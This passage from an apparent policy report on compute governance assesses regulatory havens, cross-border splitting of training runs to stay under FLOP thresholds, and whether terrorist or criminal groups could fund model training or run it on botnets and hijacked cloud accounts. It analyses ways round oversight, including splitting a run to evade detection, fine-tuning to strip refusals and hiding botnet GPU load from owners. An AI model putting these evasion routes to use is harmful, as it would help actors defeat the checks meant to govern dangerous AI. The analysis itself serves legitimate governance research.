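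### Rules in likely host countries

In 2025 neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia had a general AI law, although both had published AI principles. That April, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies operate datacenters in the kingdom under foreign law. If it passed, Saudi Arabia might have little control over what those datacenters computed.

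The Southeast Asian countries' joint 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary. Malaysia is stricter about hardware. It has required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025, and it plans disclosure rules for datacenters. These measures are mainly a response to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggests that smugglers may have brought more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. The measures help officials locate chips but don't limit what anyone trains on them.

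Other countries regulate training or datacenters. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Norway requires datacenter operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues.

Large, wealthy countries can also have weak AI rules. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties, and Britain has no law on large training runs. Most of the United States would meet the definition of a haven, because only a few states regulate such runs. A developer looking for light regulation may therefore not need to go abroad.

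### What splitting a run across borders adds

Suppose a developer splits a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP among four countries, and splitting it increases the compute needed by 30 percent. Each country would host about 10,400 chips, which would perform about 3.3 × 10^25 of the 1.3 × 10^26 operations. If each country had a limit of 10^26 FLOP and counted only the computing done within its borders, every part of the run would be legal. If the limit applied to the whole model, the run would be illegal in all four countries, but none could prove it using only the evidence at its own site.

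An official who inspected one site could count the model's parameters from the copy there, but would see only that site's share of the training text. Investigators would need records from the other three countries to calculate the total compute.

Records requested from another country can take a long time to arrive. A White House review group found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. A 90-day training run would end long before then. Governments also often refuse to help when the conduct is legal in their own country.

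American investigators can get data faster through the CLOUD Act of 2018, which, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out, allows US warrants for data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. But a warrant requires evidence of a crime, so it doesn't help if each part of the run is lawful.

Training across borders also creates risks for the developer. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations. With four hosts, four governments could seize a copy of the unfinished model. A site abroad may also be in a war zone. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon datacenters in the Middle East in March 2026, according to Brookings. The remaining sites could continue training after such an attack, but the developer would need more chips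 or more time.

### Laws that reach beyond borders

Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a country with suitable chips could require audits before training starts. This rule would apply only to datacenters in that country. A country without chips can still regulate the models that companies sell there, as the EU does with foreign developers' models.

| Rule | What it depends on | Effect of moving the training abroad |
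|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether the developer places the model on the EU market | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Whether anyone develops, deploys or operates the model in the state | None if the developer still offers it there |
| Norway's datacenter register | Where the datacenter is | Avoids the duty |
| US export controls | The type of chip, its destination and who will use it | May create a need for a license |

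A company that sells its model in Europe has the same duties whether it trains the model in Paris or in four countries with weak AI rules. If it never offers the model in Europe, European rules for AI models generally don't apply, wherever it trains. Training in countries with weak rules affects only detection, because European officials would have to rely on foreign records to check how much compute went into the model.

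The EU can fine a company with European customers and offices, but it has little power to enforce its rules against a foreign group that puts a model online for free and owns nothing in Europe. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that laws aimed at computing abroad are hard to enforce and that other states may contest them.

### Export licenses and home governments

The conditions on American export licenses bring some oversight to countries with few AI rules. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Each full purchase would equal about 80,000 H100s, based on the conversion for the B200 chip, which is enough to reach California's threshold in five weeks. The United States could refuse later purchases if a buyer broke the terms.

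American officials worry mainly about Chinese access. The remote-access rule of November 2026 limits customers from restricted countries but doesn't cap the size of a training run. A British or Brazilian company that rented the same chips for a very large run might not break any American rule.

An earlier rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, would have affected cross-border training more directly by restricting where companies could store model weights (a model's parameters). It could have ruled out some countries as hosts for a distributed run. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, call the rule "effectively dead", along with the proposed identity checks for cloud customers. They add that American regulators have fewer tools overseas, where several companies often rent space in one building and landlords rarely advertise who their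 tenants are.

Cloud companies also have to obey their home governments. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. They and the five large American owners together hold about three-quarters of it, and they must obey Washington or Beijing wherever their chips are. The two governments could close most havens if they agreed to, but they now disagree about who should have the chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are building datacenters in Southeast Asia that could stay open to customers whom American companies turn away.

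This concentration of ownership may not last. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, other countries worried mostly about an American "kill switch", which strengthened the case for having their own AI. Washington would find nationally owned datacenters harder to control, although almost all would still need foreign chips.

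### Tax havens and ship registries

Tax havens attract profits by offering low rates and secrecy, and companies can move those profits on paper without moving factories or staff. Ship registries work similarly. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping tonnage, although most of the owners are elsewhere. Any country with a government office and a suitable law can enter either business.

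A country can't become a compute haven through weak AI rules alone. It also needs electricity, cooling and thousands of scarce, traceable chips from a handful of manufacturers. A foreign government can cut off the supply of new chips, a risk that tax havens don't face because they need no imported equipment.

The comparison works better for the finished model, which its owner can move as easily as money. Shipping is also a useful precedent for regulating it. Port authorities inspect foreign ships whatever flag they fly, and can detain unsafe ones. The EU's AI Act similarly regulates a model when its developer brings it to the European market. But unlike a port inspector examining a ship's hull, a regulator can't tell how much compute went into a model by examining the finished model.

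### Countries outside a treaty

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would make havens much more valuable, because its members would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. It also includes hardware controls meant to prevent havens. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales of AI chips and the machines that make them to non-members would face a presumption of denial.

Non-members could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would check that nobody used them for a banned run. Scher and colleagues mention a complete ban on cloud rentals and on online access to finished models as a further step if necessary.

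Splitting a run among member states would not make it legal. The draft requires each member to stop forbidden training by anyone in its jurisdiction. Its rules on research also cover a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, and each of the three states would have to prevent its part of the work. Inspectors might find a cross-border run easier to investigate, because the draft allows 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, or up to 100 for a run spread across five member states.

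Chips that a non-member already owns are a bigger problem. A country outside the treaty with 80,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours, and an embargo on new chips would not immediately reduce that capacity. The draft treaty therefore provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters during that time. It could still face the same measures afterwards.

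Many of the countries under these rules would have had no part in writing them. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council that governs the treaty. Other members could propose amendments, but the council could reject them and change the treaty without their consent. A country that has never trained a large model could lose the chance to buy the necessary chips if it refused rules made by the two countries that have trained the most. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, which coordinates digital policy across the continent, describes a "computing divide" and calls it a matter of sovereignty (NZ Herald).

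Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next-closest developer would catch up within about two years. They add that joining brings access to chips, and that the council could add members. This reasonably answers the complaint about access, but it doesn't give smaller countries a vote. The draft treaty models its council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 members. A larger council would decide more slowly, which is a drawback when the rules have to keep up with AI research. But a treaty that depends on almost every country joining also has to persuade governments that it is fair, and those that stay out are the most likely to host a banned run.

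## Could terrorist, criminal or extremist groups afford to train a dangerous model?

Terrorist groups, drug cartels and ransomware gangs can't host a banned training run openly, as a government outside a treaty can, because the police or a foreign air force may shut down any datacenter they find. Several of these groups take in enough money to rent chips for a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Turning that money into a working model would be much harder, and they can download a good one for free.

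### Group incomes and the cost of a run

*Caliphate in Decline* (2017), a report by ICSR, a research centre on radicalisation at King's College London, estimates that Islamic State took in up to $1.9 billion in 2014, when it held much of Iraq and Syria, and at most $870 million in 2016. The US Treasury put the group's 2015 income at about $1 billion, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

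Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia and political party, had a budget of roughly $1 billion a year before its latest war with Israel. Iran provided about $700 million of that, according to a State Department estimate cited in Israel Hayom's *Hezbollah faces worst financial crisis in years* (2026). Al-Qaeda needed much less, about $30 million a year before the 2001 attacks, according to a CIA estimate that the 9/11 Commission reported.

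Estimates of drug cartels' income are old and vary widely. In 2010 the US Department of Homeland Security estimated that $19 billion to $29 billion in criminal proceeds flowed from the United States to Mexico every year. RAND researchers put the Mexican groups' gross revenue from drug exports at $6 billion to $7 billion. Both estimates cover many rival organizations, and there is no reliable public budget for a single cartel.

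Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal data and demand payment, collected $892 million in 2024 and about $820 million in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. A single gang earns far less. American prosecutors say that LockBit, for years one of the most active, received at least $500 million between 2020 and 2024, of which its administrator kept about a fifth. Thieves stole $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025). North Korea took 59 percent of it, leaving about $1.4 billion for everyone else.

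Small extremist cells have very little money by comparison. Emilie Oftedal of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment studied 40 jihadist cells that plotted attacks in Europe between 1994 and 2013 and found that three-quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000.

The table compares these sums with the rent for a single run at October 2026 prices.

| Group | Money | 10^24 FLOP ($1.9 million) | 10^25 FLOP ($19 million) | 10^26 FLOP ($190 million) |
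|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Mexican drug exporters, around 2010 | $6 billion to $7 billion a year | 0.03 percent | 0.3 percent | 3 percent |
| Islamic State, 2014 | Up to $1.9 billion a year | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| Hezbollah, before the war | About $1 billion a year | 0.2 percent | 2 percent | 19 percent |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | Over $1 billion in assets | 0.2 percent | 2 percent | 19 percent |
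| All ransomware gangs, 2025 | $820 million a year | 0.2 percent | 2 percent | 23 percent |
| LockBit, 2020 to 2024 | About $125 million a year | 1.5 percent | 15 percent | 150 percent |
| Al-Qaeda, before 2001 | About $30 million a year | 6 percent | 63 percent | 630 percent |
| Typical jihadist cell in Europe | Under $10,000 in total | Over 190 times its money | Over 1,900 times | Over 19,000 times |

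These percentages understate the cost of a real project because they cover only the final training run and assume the group can rent chips. Experiments would at least double the cost. A group that had to buy its own hardware would need about $220 million for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP. If it used many small sites on ordinary internet connections, it would need perhaps three times as much, which is about two-thirds of Hezbollah's pre-war budget.

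### What the money already pays for

A group's income can be far larger than the money it has to spare, as Hezbollah's finances show. Iran's Revolutionary Guards sent the group more than $1 billion between January and early November 2025, according to the US Treasury's sanctions office, as reported by S&P Global. The Middle East Institute says Hezbollah used the money to import military equipment, build missiles and drones, recruit fighters and pay salaries. Burman (2026), in *Hezbollah's Financing Strategies*, counts more than 60,000 people on its payroll in Lebanon. A billion dollars split among them would be less than $17,000 each, even if none of it went to weapons.

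Hezbollah was also short of cash. *Global Gangsters* (Levitt, 2025), testimony to a US Senate caucus, describes how the group gave residents postdated checks to rebuild their homes, then suspended payment before most of them received anything. Hezbollah asked Iran for another $2 billion to recover from the war, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. An AI project would have to compete for money with widows' pensions and new rockets, and it would depend on funding from Iran, which cut its payments by 40 percent in 2009, according to Levitt.

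Islamic State ruled over eight million people at its peak, and its income averaged $81 million a month in spring 2015, according to the Wilson Center's *ISIS After the Caliphate* (2018). That is about $120 a year for each resident, and it had to cover the costs of a government. Most of the income came from taxes, oil and confiscations, so it fell as the group lost territory. By July 2016 it was about $440 million a year, less than half the 2015 level. The group could easily have run out of money for a project that took several years to assemble chips and engineers.

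Criminals have a simpler reason not to train their own model: they want a profit, and a gang would need to expect a great deal of extra income from the model to justify the cost. The median ransom payment in 2025 was nearly $60,000, so renting the compute for 10^25 FLOP would cost as much as about 320 payments. The share of victims who paid also fell from 63 percent in 2024 to 29 percent in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

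Instead of training a model, a terrorist group can usually carry out a cheap attack. ICSR (2017) expected Islamic State's falling income to have little immediate effect on its attacks abroad, because they "tend to be inexpensive and self-financed". Even the 9/11 plot cost only $400,000 to $500,000, about a fortieth of the cost of renting compute for one 10^25 FLOP training run.

### Buying chips in secret

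Much of this money is also hard to spend on computing power. Couriers carry cash for Hezbollah on commercial flights between Lebanon, Turkey, the Emirates and Iran, up to hundreds of millions of dollars in total, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Increases Sanctions on Hizballah and Targets Network Smuggling Millions in Cash*. Large cloud companies don't accept cash. US sanctions also bar American companies from supplying goods or services to a listed group, and foreign banks that handle a significant payment for one risk losing access to the American financial system. A dealer in smuggled chips might accept cash and sell to a sanctioned group.

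The seller could also be working for an enemy. In 2024, Israel detonated explosives inside thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought through Israeli front companies. A group that secretly bought 400 servers from unfamiliar middlemen would face the same danger, and even a server that only reported its location could expose the project.

Israel also bombed branches of al-Qard al-Hasan, Hezbollah's unofficial bank, and a vault beneath an apartment building in Beirut. A datacenter in the same city would be at least as good a target. Distributed training would protect a group like Hezbollah against a single strike, as it would protect a state, but the group would have trouble getting the extra hardware and technicians.

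### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, is the best-documented case of a rich group that failed to buy competence. The cult had more than $1 billion in assets and recruited scientists in Japan and Russia, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, but its biological program, which ran on and off from 1990, apparently harmed no one.

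Much of what outsiders know about this program comes from interviews with senior members, some on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarizes the results. The cult made an estimated 450 metric tons of a liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. The liquid had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it didn't get sick, but the cult still sprayed it around Tokyo.

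Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program failed partly because of a lack of skill. The man in charge had done doctoral work in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. Danzig argued that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). The cult's leaders also lost interest quickly. They sent people to Serbia to research earthquake machines and bought land in Australia to look for uranium. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that a paranoid and sometimes violent organization is a poor place for sound scientific judgment.

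Secrecy added to the cult's difficulties. It avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, presumably because it feared the police would trace its orders, and had to use material of doubtful quality. When police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the others expected a raid and dismantled their laboratories, although the police knew nothing about the weapons. A group that trained a model in secret would have similar problems. It might avoid the cloud companies with the best equipment because they check their customers, and an unrelated arrest could make it abandon a training run partway through.

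One difference from Aum, which could spend months producing something useless without finding out, is that developers measure a model's errors throughout training and so notice a failing run quickly. Developers can also test a method on a small model for a few hundred dollars. Much of the work follows published recipes, which makes it closer to chemistry in Danzig's terms, although running a large cluster still takes practice.

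Aum's chemical program, however, suggests that a wealthy group with patient leaders might get further than Aum's biologists did, especially if nobody is looking for it. After years of trial and error, the cult made sarin that killed 13 people in the subway and injured more than 6,000. According to Fox News' *Study*, the report by Danzig and colleagues calls the cult's persistence the key to that success. The cult had time to persist because the authorities didn't stop it. Japanese police took samples in 1993 after neighbors complained about a foul smell from a cult building, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. American agencies had hardly noticed the cult.

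### What would count as dangerous?

Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model as one that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. He doesn't think existing models meet this definition. A group that could afford only 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would be very unlikely to build the first such model, because companies have used far more compute without building one.

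A model could also be dangerous in a more modest sense, by helping its owner commit fraud, break into computers or make a weapon. Training compute predicts this kind of danger less well, particularly in biology. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on most models only above 10^26 FLOP, but it set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. The order didn't explain the lower threshold, but the likely reason is that biological models are far smaller than language models, so the general threshold would have missed them all, even though a specialized model trained with a thousandth of the compute might help someone design a harmful agent.

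By the table's arithmetic, training a model with 10^23 FLOP would take 32 chips rented for 90 days, for about $190,000. Every group in the table except the small cell could pay that. The most prominent biological models have already used more compute. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP, and Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025, took about twice that. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, partly for safety. The American threshold ended when President Trump revoked the order, and California's SB 53 has no similar threshold.

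Even a good biological model only generates sequences. Someone still has to make and test them in a laboratory, and Aum failed at that kind of work.

Evidence is mixed on whether current chatbots can supply that missing skill. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered 44 percent of questions about practical laboratory problems correctly, while expert virologists scored 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make weapons.

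But laboratory work requires more than answering questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices tried a series of ordinary laboratory tasks, some with language models and others with only the internet. About 5 percent of those with models and 7 percent of those without completed the core sequence, which is not a significant difference. Those with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit is possible, and newer models may help more. Still, if the leading models of mid-2025 made so little difference, a group's own model would have to be unusually good to justify the expense of training it.

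### Downloading a model instead

Most of the compute in a training run goes into general abilities such as language, factual knowledge and programming. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, already have these abilities. Training one such model, DeepSeek-V3, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $6 million at the rental prices used here. A group can download it for free and does not need a team capable of training it.

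Further training is cheap too. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on another billion word fragments, roughly the text of 10,000 books, takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 290 chip-hours, and costs some $800. That is about 1/24,000 of the compute used in a run at the EU's threshold, so no compute threshold could sensibly cover it. Further training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

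Running the finished model takes little hardware. According to Barnett, a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte of storage.

Criminals can also pay for a commercial service. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them, with some demands above $500,000. However, the company providing the service can see what its customers are doing and close their accounts, as Anthropic did in this case, while someone running a downloaded model has no company supervising them.

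A terrorist or criminal group that carried out a distributed run of 10^25 FLOP would spend at least $19 million, and probably several times that, on a model likely to be worse than those it could download for free. Distributed training from scratch is an unlikely threat from such groups as long as companies keep releasing strong open-weight models. The groups could still be dangerous, but rules on large training runs affect them mainly by influencing which models others train and release.

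This could change if developers stopped releasing strong models, or released only models that lacked the knowledge a group wanted. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of a small language model. The model then resisted up to 300 million word fragments of further training on that material, although it could still use such information if a user supplied it. If leading developers did this reliably, a determined group would have to do more training itself. It would probably still start from an open-weight model, though, because releasing a model is, according to Barnett, almost impossible to reverse.

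### Falling costs, rich individuals and front companies

The cost of training a model with a given capability is falling fast. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, the low end of the range Barnett cites, a model that costs $19 million to train today will cost about $700,000 in three years. At 10-fold a year, it will cost $19,000, which a few people could pay from their savings. These estimates assume that rental prices stay the same and that the group keeps up with new methods, which is doubtful for people who work in hiding. Cheaper training also benefits the companies that release open-weight models, so the models a group can download for free should keep improving. Falling costs matter most if those releases end, because a group could then afford to train the kind of model it used to download.

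A rich individual would avoid many of the problems that hold back a militia. Forbes counted more than 3,000 billionaires in 2025, and $19 million is at most 2 percent of each one's fortune. A billionaire could start an ordinary AI company, hire experienced engineers at market salaries and rent chips under a real name, without telling the staff what the model was for. Very few billionaires would want to cause a catastrophe. Rumors about a terrorist's wealth can also be badly wrong. The 9/11 Commission found that Osama bin Laden had received about $1 million a year from his family and did not have the $300 million fortune many people believed he had.

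Front companies are a more established method. Alaa Hassan Hamieh, a Hezbollah financier, ran a network with companies and associates in Lebanon, Syria, Poland, Slovenia, Qatar and Canada. The network diverted more than $100 million after 2020, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Network Diverting Funds to Benefit Hizballah*. At today's prices, that would be enough to rent the chips for five training runs of 10^25 FLOP. Aum had its own computer business and bought first-rate equipment for its chemical plant over the counter.

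A cloud provider with lax customer checks might accept either group's companies, and several front companies could split a large order among providers. But the network would have to recruit people who could run such a training job, and the US Treasury eventually traced Hamieh's companies. A small trading company with no AI staff would also look suspicious to a provider that asked why it wanted the chips.

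## Could criminals train a model on hijacked computers?

A gang that can't rent or buy chips without attracting attention could try to steal computing power instead. Criminals already run botnets, networks of devices they have infected with malicious software and control remotely. Some botnets have millions of devices. On generous assumptions, 100,000 hijacked gaming computers could perform 10^24 operations in about five months. In practice they would probably take much longer, and there is no known case of criminals training a large model this way.

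### What large botnets consist of

Training a language model takes graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and a lot of memory. Some home computers have a suitable GPU, so the most relevant botnet is 911 S5. The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* describes it as a network of "millions of residential Windows computers" that Chinese citizen YunHe Wang and others allegedly built between 2014 and 2022.

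Many newer botnets consist mainly of simpler devices. Krebs on Security (2025), a cybercrime news site, reported that Aisuru had infected at least 700,000 routers, security cameras and similar devices by October 2025. The FBI's warning about BADBOX 2.0, *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity*, lists TV streaming devices, projectors, digital picture frames and car entertainment systems. The newest case is XCPE, which Google and its partners dismantled in November 2026. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that a Chinese manufacturer had shipped more than 1.3 million TV boxes with the malware preinstalled.

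| Botnet | Reported size | Main devices | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 911 S5 | Millions of computers, 19 million internet addresses | Home Windows computers | Reselling connections |
| Asocks | At least 17 million | Computers, phones, tablets, routers, cameras | Reselling connections |
| BADBOX 2.0 | Over 10 million | TV boxes and other Android devices | Advertising fraud, reselling connections |
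| XCPE | Over 1.3 million | TV boxes | Reselling connections, advertising fraud |
| Aisuru | 700,000 to 4 million | Routers, cameras | Attack traffic |
| Kimwolf | Over 2 million | Smart TVs, TV boxes | Attack traffic |

The BADBOX 2.0 figure comes from Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025), and the Kimwolf figure from The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026). The Dutch cybersecurity agency, NCSC (2026), counted the devices in Asocks but did not publish how many were computers. NL Times' *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (2026) reports that the devices also included routers and security cameras.

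These totals can greatly overstate how many devices a botnet has available at one time. SiliconANGLE's *Department of Justice says it has taken down a large botnet* (2024) points out, about 911 S5, that an internet address doesn't correspond to one computer. The SocksEscort botnet infected 369,000 devices over 16 years but had only about 8,000 routers in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices*. Estimates for the same botnet also differ. The table's upper figure for Aisuru comes from *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco), which puts the botnet's size at 1 to 4 million.

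Routers and cameras have no useful GPU. TV boxes have a small GPU, which might perform 5 × 10^10 operations per second, about 1/800 of a gaming card's speed. Ten million boxes would together have the same peak speed as 12,500 gaming computers. But a typical box has only a few gigabytes of memory, most of which it needs for its own software, so criminals could hardly use it for training.

### 100,000 gaming computers

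The useful speed of a hijacked network is the number of computers, multiplied by the peak speed of each one, the share of time it is available, and the share of its peak speed that contributes to training. The example here assumes:

- 100,000 computers with a gaming GPU. If one infected home computer in 20 had such a card, the botnet would need two million computers.
- A peak speed of 4 × 10^13 operations per second. Nvidia's RTX 3070, a popular card from 2020, is about this fast with 16-bit numbers.
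- Availability 20 percent of the time, or nearly five hours a day.
- An efficiency of 10 percent, compared with about 40 percent in a datacenter.

Together, the hijacked computers would perform 8 × 10^16 operations per second. The network would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, in about 145 days, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about four years. Just 200 H100s in a datacenter would be equally fast, so one H100 is equivalent to 500 hijacked computers.

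The number of computers, their availability and their efficiency are all guesses. The next table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 days | 4 years |
| 1 million computers | 14 days | 145 days |
| 30 percent efficiency | 48 days | 1.3 years |
| 5 percent availability | 1.6 years | 16 years |
| 1 percent efficiency | 4 years | 40 years |
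| 10,000 computers | 4 years | 40 years |

Errors in these assumptions multiply. With 10,000 computers and 1 percent efficiency, even a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 40 years. The most favorable row, which assumes a million gaming computers, is the least realistic. If one computer in 20 had a suitable card, it would require a botnet of 20 million home computers, more than the total number of devices in any botnet listed above.

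### Why 10 percent efficiency is optimistic

An RTX 3070 has 8 gigabytes of memory. Standard training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also stores gradients and running averages. So one card can train a model with at most 500 million parameters, far fewer than the 70 billion or more in many large models. Using 10^24 FLOP on such a small model would waste most of the computing, and would take about 330 trillion word fragments of training text, more than 20 times as much as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3.

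About 20,000 computers would be available at any moment, each with its own copy of the model, and these copies would also drift apart during training. On Epoch AI's naive extrapolation, training with 20,000 copies would take about seven times as much compute as training with one. That alone would reduce a datacenter's 40 percent efficiency to about 6 percent.

Alternatively, each group of computers could split a copy of one large model among its members. A common rule of thumb, 20 word fragments of training data per parameter, gives a best model size of roughly 90 billion parameters for 10^24 FLOP. A model of that size would need about 180 gaming cards just to store its parameters and the training software's records. Each computer would process a few layers and send the results to the next one over a home internet connection.

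Home internet connections are too slow for training a model across hijacked computers. Each computer would have to pass on about 20 kilobytes for every word fragment. With an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, it could send results for about 125 word fragments per second, while its GPU could process more than 5,000. The GPUs would run at about 1 percent of their peak speed. Compressing the data would help, but it would have to shrink about 40-fold for the connection to keep up with the GPU.

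Hijacked computers would also keep dropping out of the training run. If each stayed available for five hours at a time, a group of 180 would lose one about every 100 seconds, when an owner started a game or switched the computer off. The criminals would have to find a replacement each time and send it the missing part of the model. Researchers who train on volunteers' computers face the same problem, but their volunteers want the project to succeed and can leave their machines running.

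A criminal also can't trust results from hijacked computers. Some would be wrong because of overheating or faulty memory, and a security researcher or rival gang with access to an infected computer could send back false results. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020), a paper on training with volunteers' hardware, warns that malicious participants could attack even a legitimate project. The simplest check is to give the same work to two computers and compare the answers, but that would double the 145 days to 290.

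### Would the owners notice?

Malicious software that resells an internet connection needs little computing power. IT-Online's *Set-top box botnet hit more than 41 000 SA homes* (2026) notes that a device in the XCPE botnet could look and perform normally. Training is much easier to notice because a gaming card at full load draws about 220 watts, its fans get louder, and games or videos may stutter. The available cards in the example would together use more than 20 times as much electricity as the 200 equivalent H100s, and the computers' owners would pay for it.

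But many owners might not find the cause. The 2020 paper warns that attackers could train models on hacked machines "unnoticed by the machine owner", as they already do to mine cryptocurrency. Criminals could also run the GPU only when nobody was using the computer, although this would leave less time for training. Training could continue even if some owners noticed. If 10 percent of the computers dropped out every month, about 60 percent would remain after 145 days, and new infections could replace the others.

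The police may be a bigger threat to such a training run than the computers' owners. A hijacked network has no datacenter to register and orders no chips, so compute oversight would probably miss it. However, security companies and police forces already look for botnets, and in 2026 they disrupted Aisuru and Kimwolf in March, Asocks in May and XCPE in November. They sometimes take years to act. 911 S5 operated for about eight years and SocksEscort for 16, so a training run of several months could finish first. A four-year run would be riskier. A botnet can also survive for a long time without being large. TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints* describes Sality, which authorities disrupted in September 2026.

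### What criminals do with botnets instead

Most botnets in the first table make money from their victims' internet connections. Operators of a "residential proxy" service let customers send traffic through a stranger's home, which hides the customer's location. A cheap TV box works just as well for this as a gaming computer. Wang allegedly received about $99 million from selling access to 911 S5 between 2018 and July 2022, or roughly $22 million a year.

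Attack traffic also depends on many connections. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, infected devices send so much data to a website that it stops working. The Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets together produced a record 31.4 terabits per second in a 35-second attack in November 2025. Such a short attack doesn't depend on any one device staying available for hours. The botnets' operators also sold access to other criminals, and some attackers demanded extortion payments, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*.

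Cryptocurrency mining is the existing use of hijacked computers closest to AI training, because it uses the processor heavily for long periods. But in mining, each machine can work on its own, and losing one doesn't interrupt the others. In 2018 the security company Proofpoint described Smominru, a botnet of more than 526,000 Windows machines, most of them probably servers. It earned about $8,500 a day, less than 2 cents per machine.

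Renting 200 H100s costs about $13,000 a day at October 2026 prices, so each gaming computer in the example would provide AI computing worth about 13 cents a day. That is more than Smominru earned per machine, but criminals would need to find a use or a buyer for the computing. Renting enough chips to perform 10^25 FLOP would cost $19 million, which Wang's alleged income from a single year would have covered. The hijacked gaming computers would need four years to do the same work. A criminal with a successful botnet would do better to sell access to it and spend the money on chips, unless no supplier would accept the money.

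### Hijacked cloud accounts

Stolen access to a datacenter is more useful than a botnet. The chips are faster, have much more memory, run all day and communicate over fast internal links. A thief who controlled 200 H100s in one datacenter would match the whole botnet in the example and avoid most of its technical problems.

Criminals have already stolen cloud computing on a large scale, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. American prosecutors accused a Singaporean man, Ho Jun Jia, of using stolen identities to obtain more than $5 million of cloud services in 2017 and 2018. Charles Parks pleaded guilty to a 2021 fraud that cost two cloud providers more than $3.5 million and produced less than $1 million of cryptocurrency. In 2024, Ukrainian police arrested a man who had allegedly hijacked cloud accounts to mine $2 million of cryptocurrency.

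At October 2026 prices, $3.5 million would rent enough H100s for about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. So in at least two cases, the stolen computing was worth more than a run at the proposed treaty limit would cost. Neither man could have trained such a model with the hardware he used, since the H100 didn't exist yet. Today's thieves would also compete with paying customers for scarce chips, and cloud companies usually limit how many GPUs an account can start.

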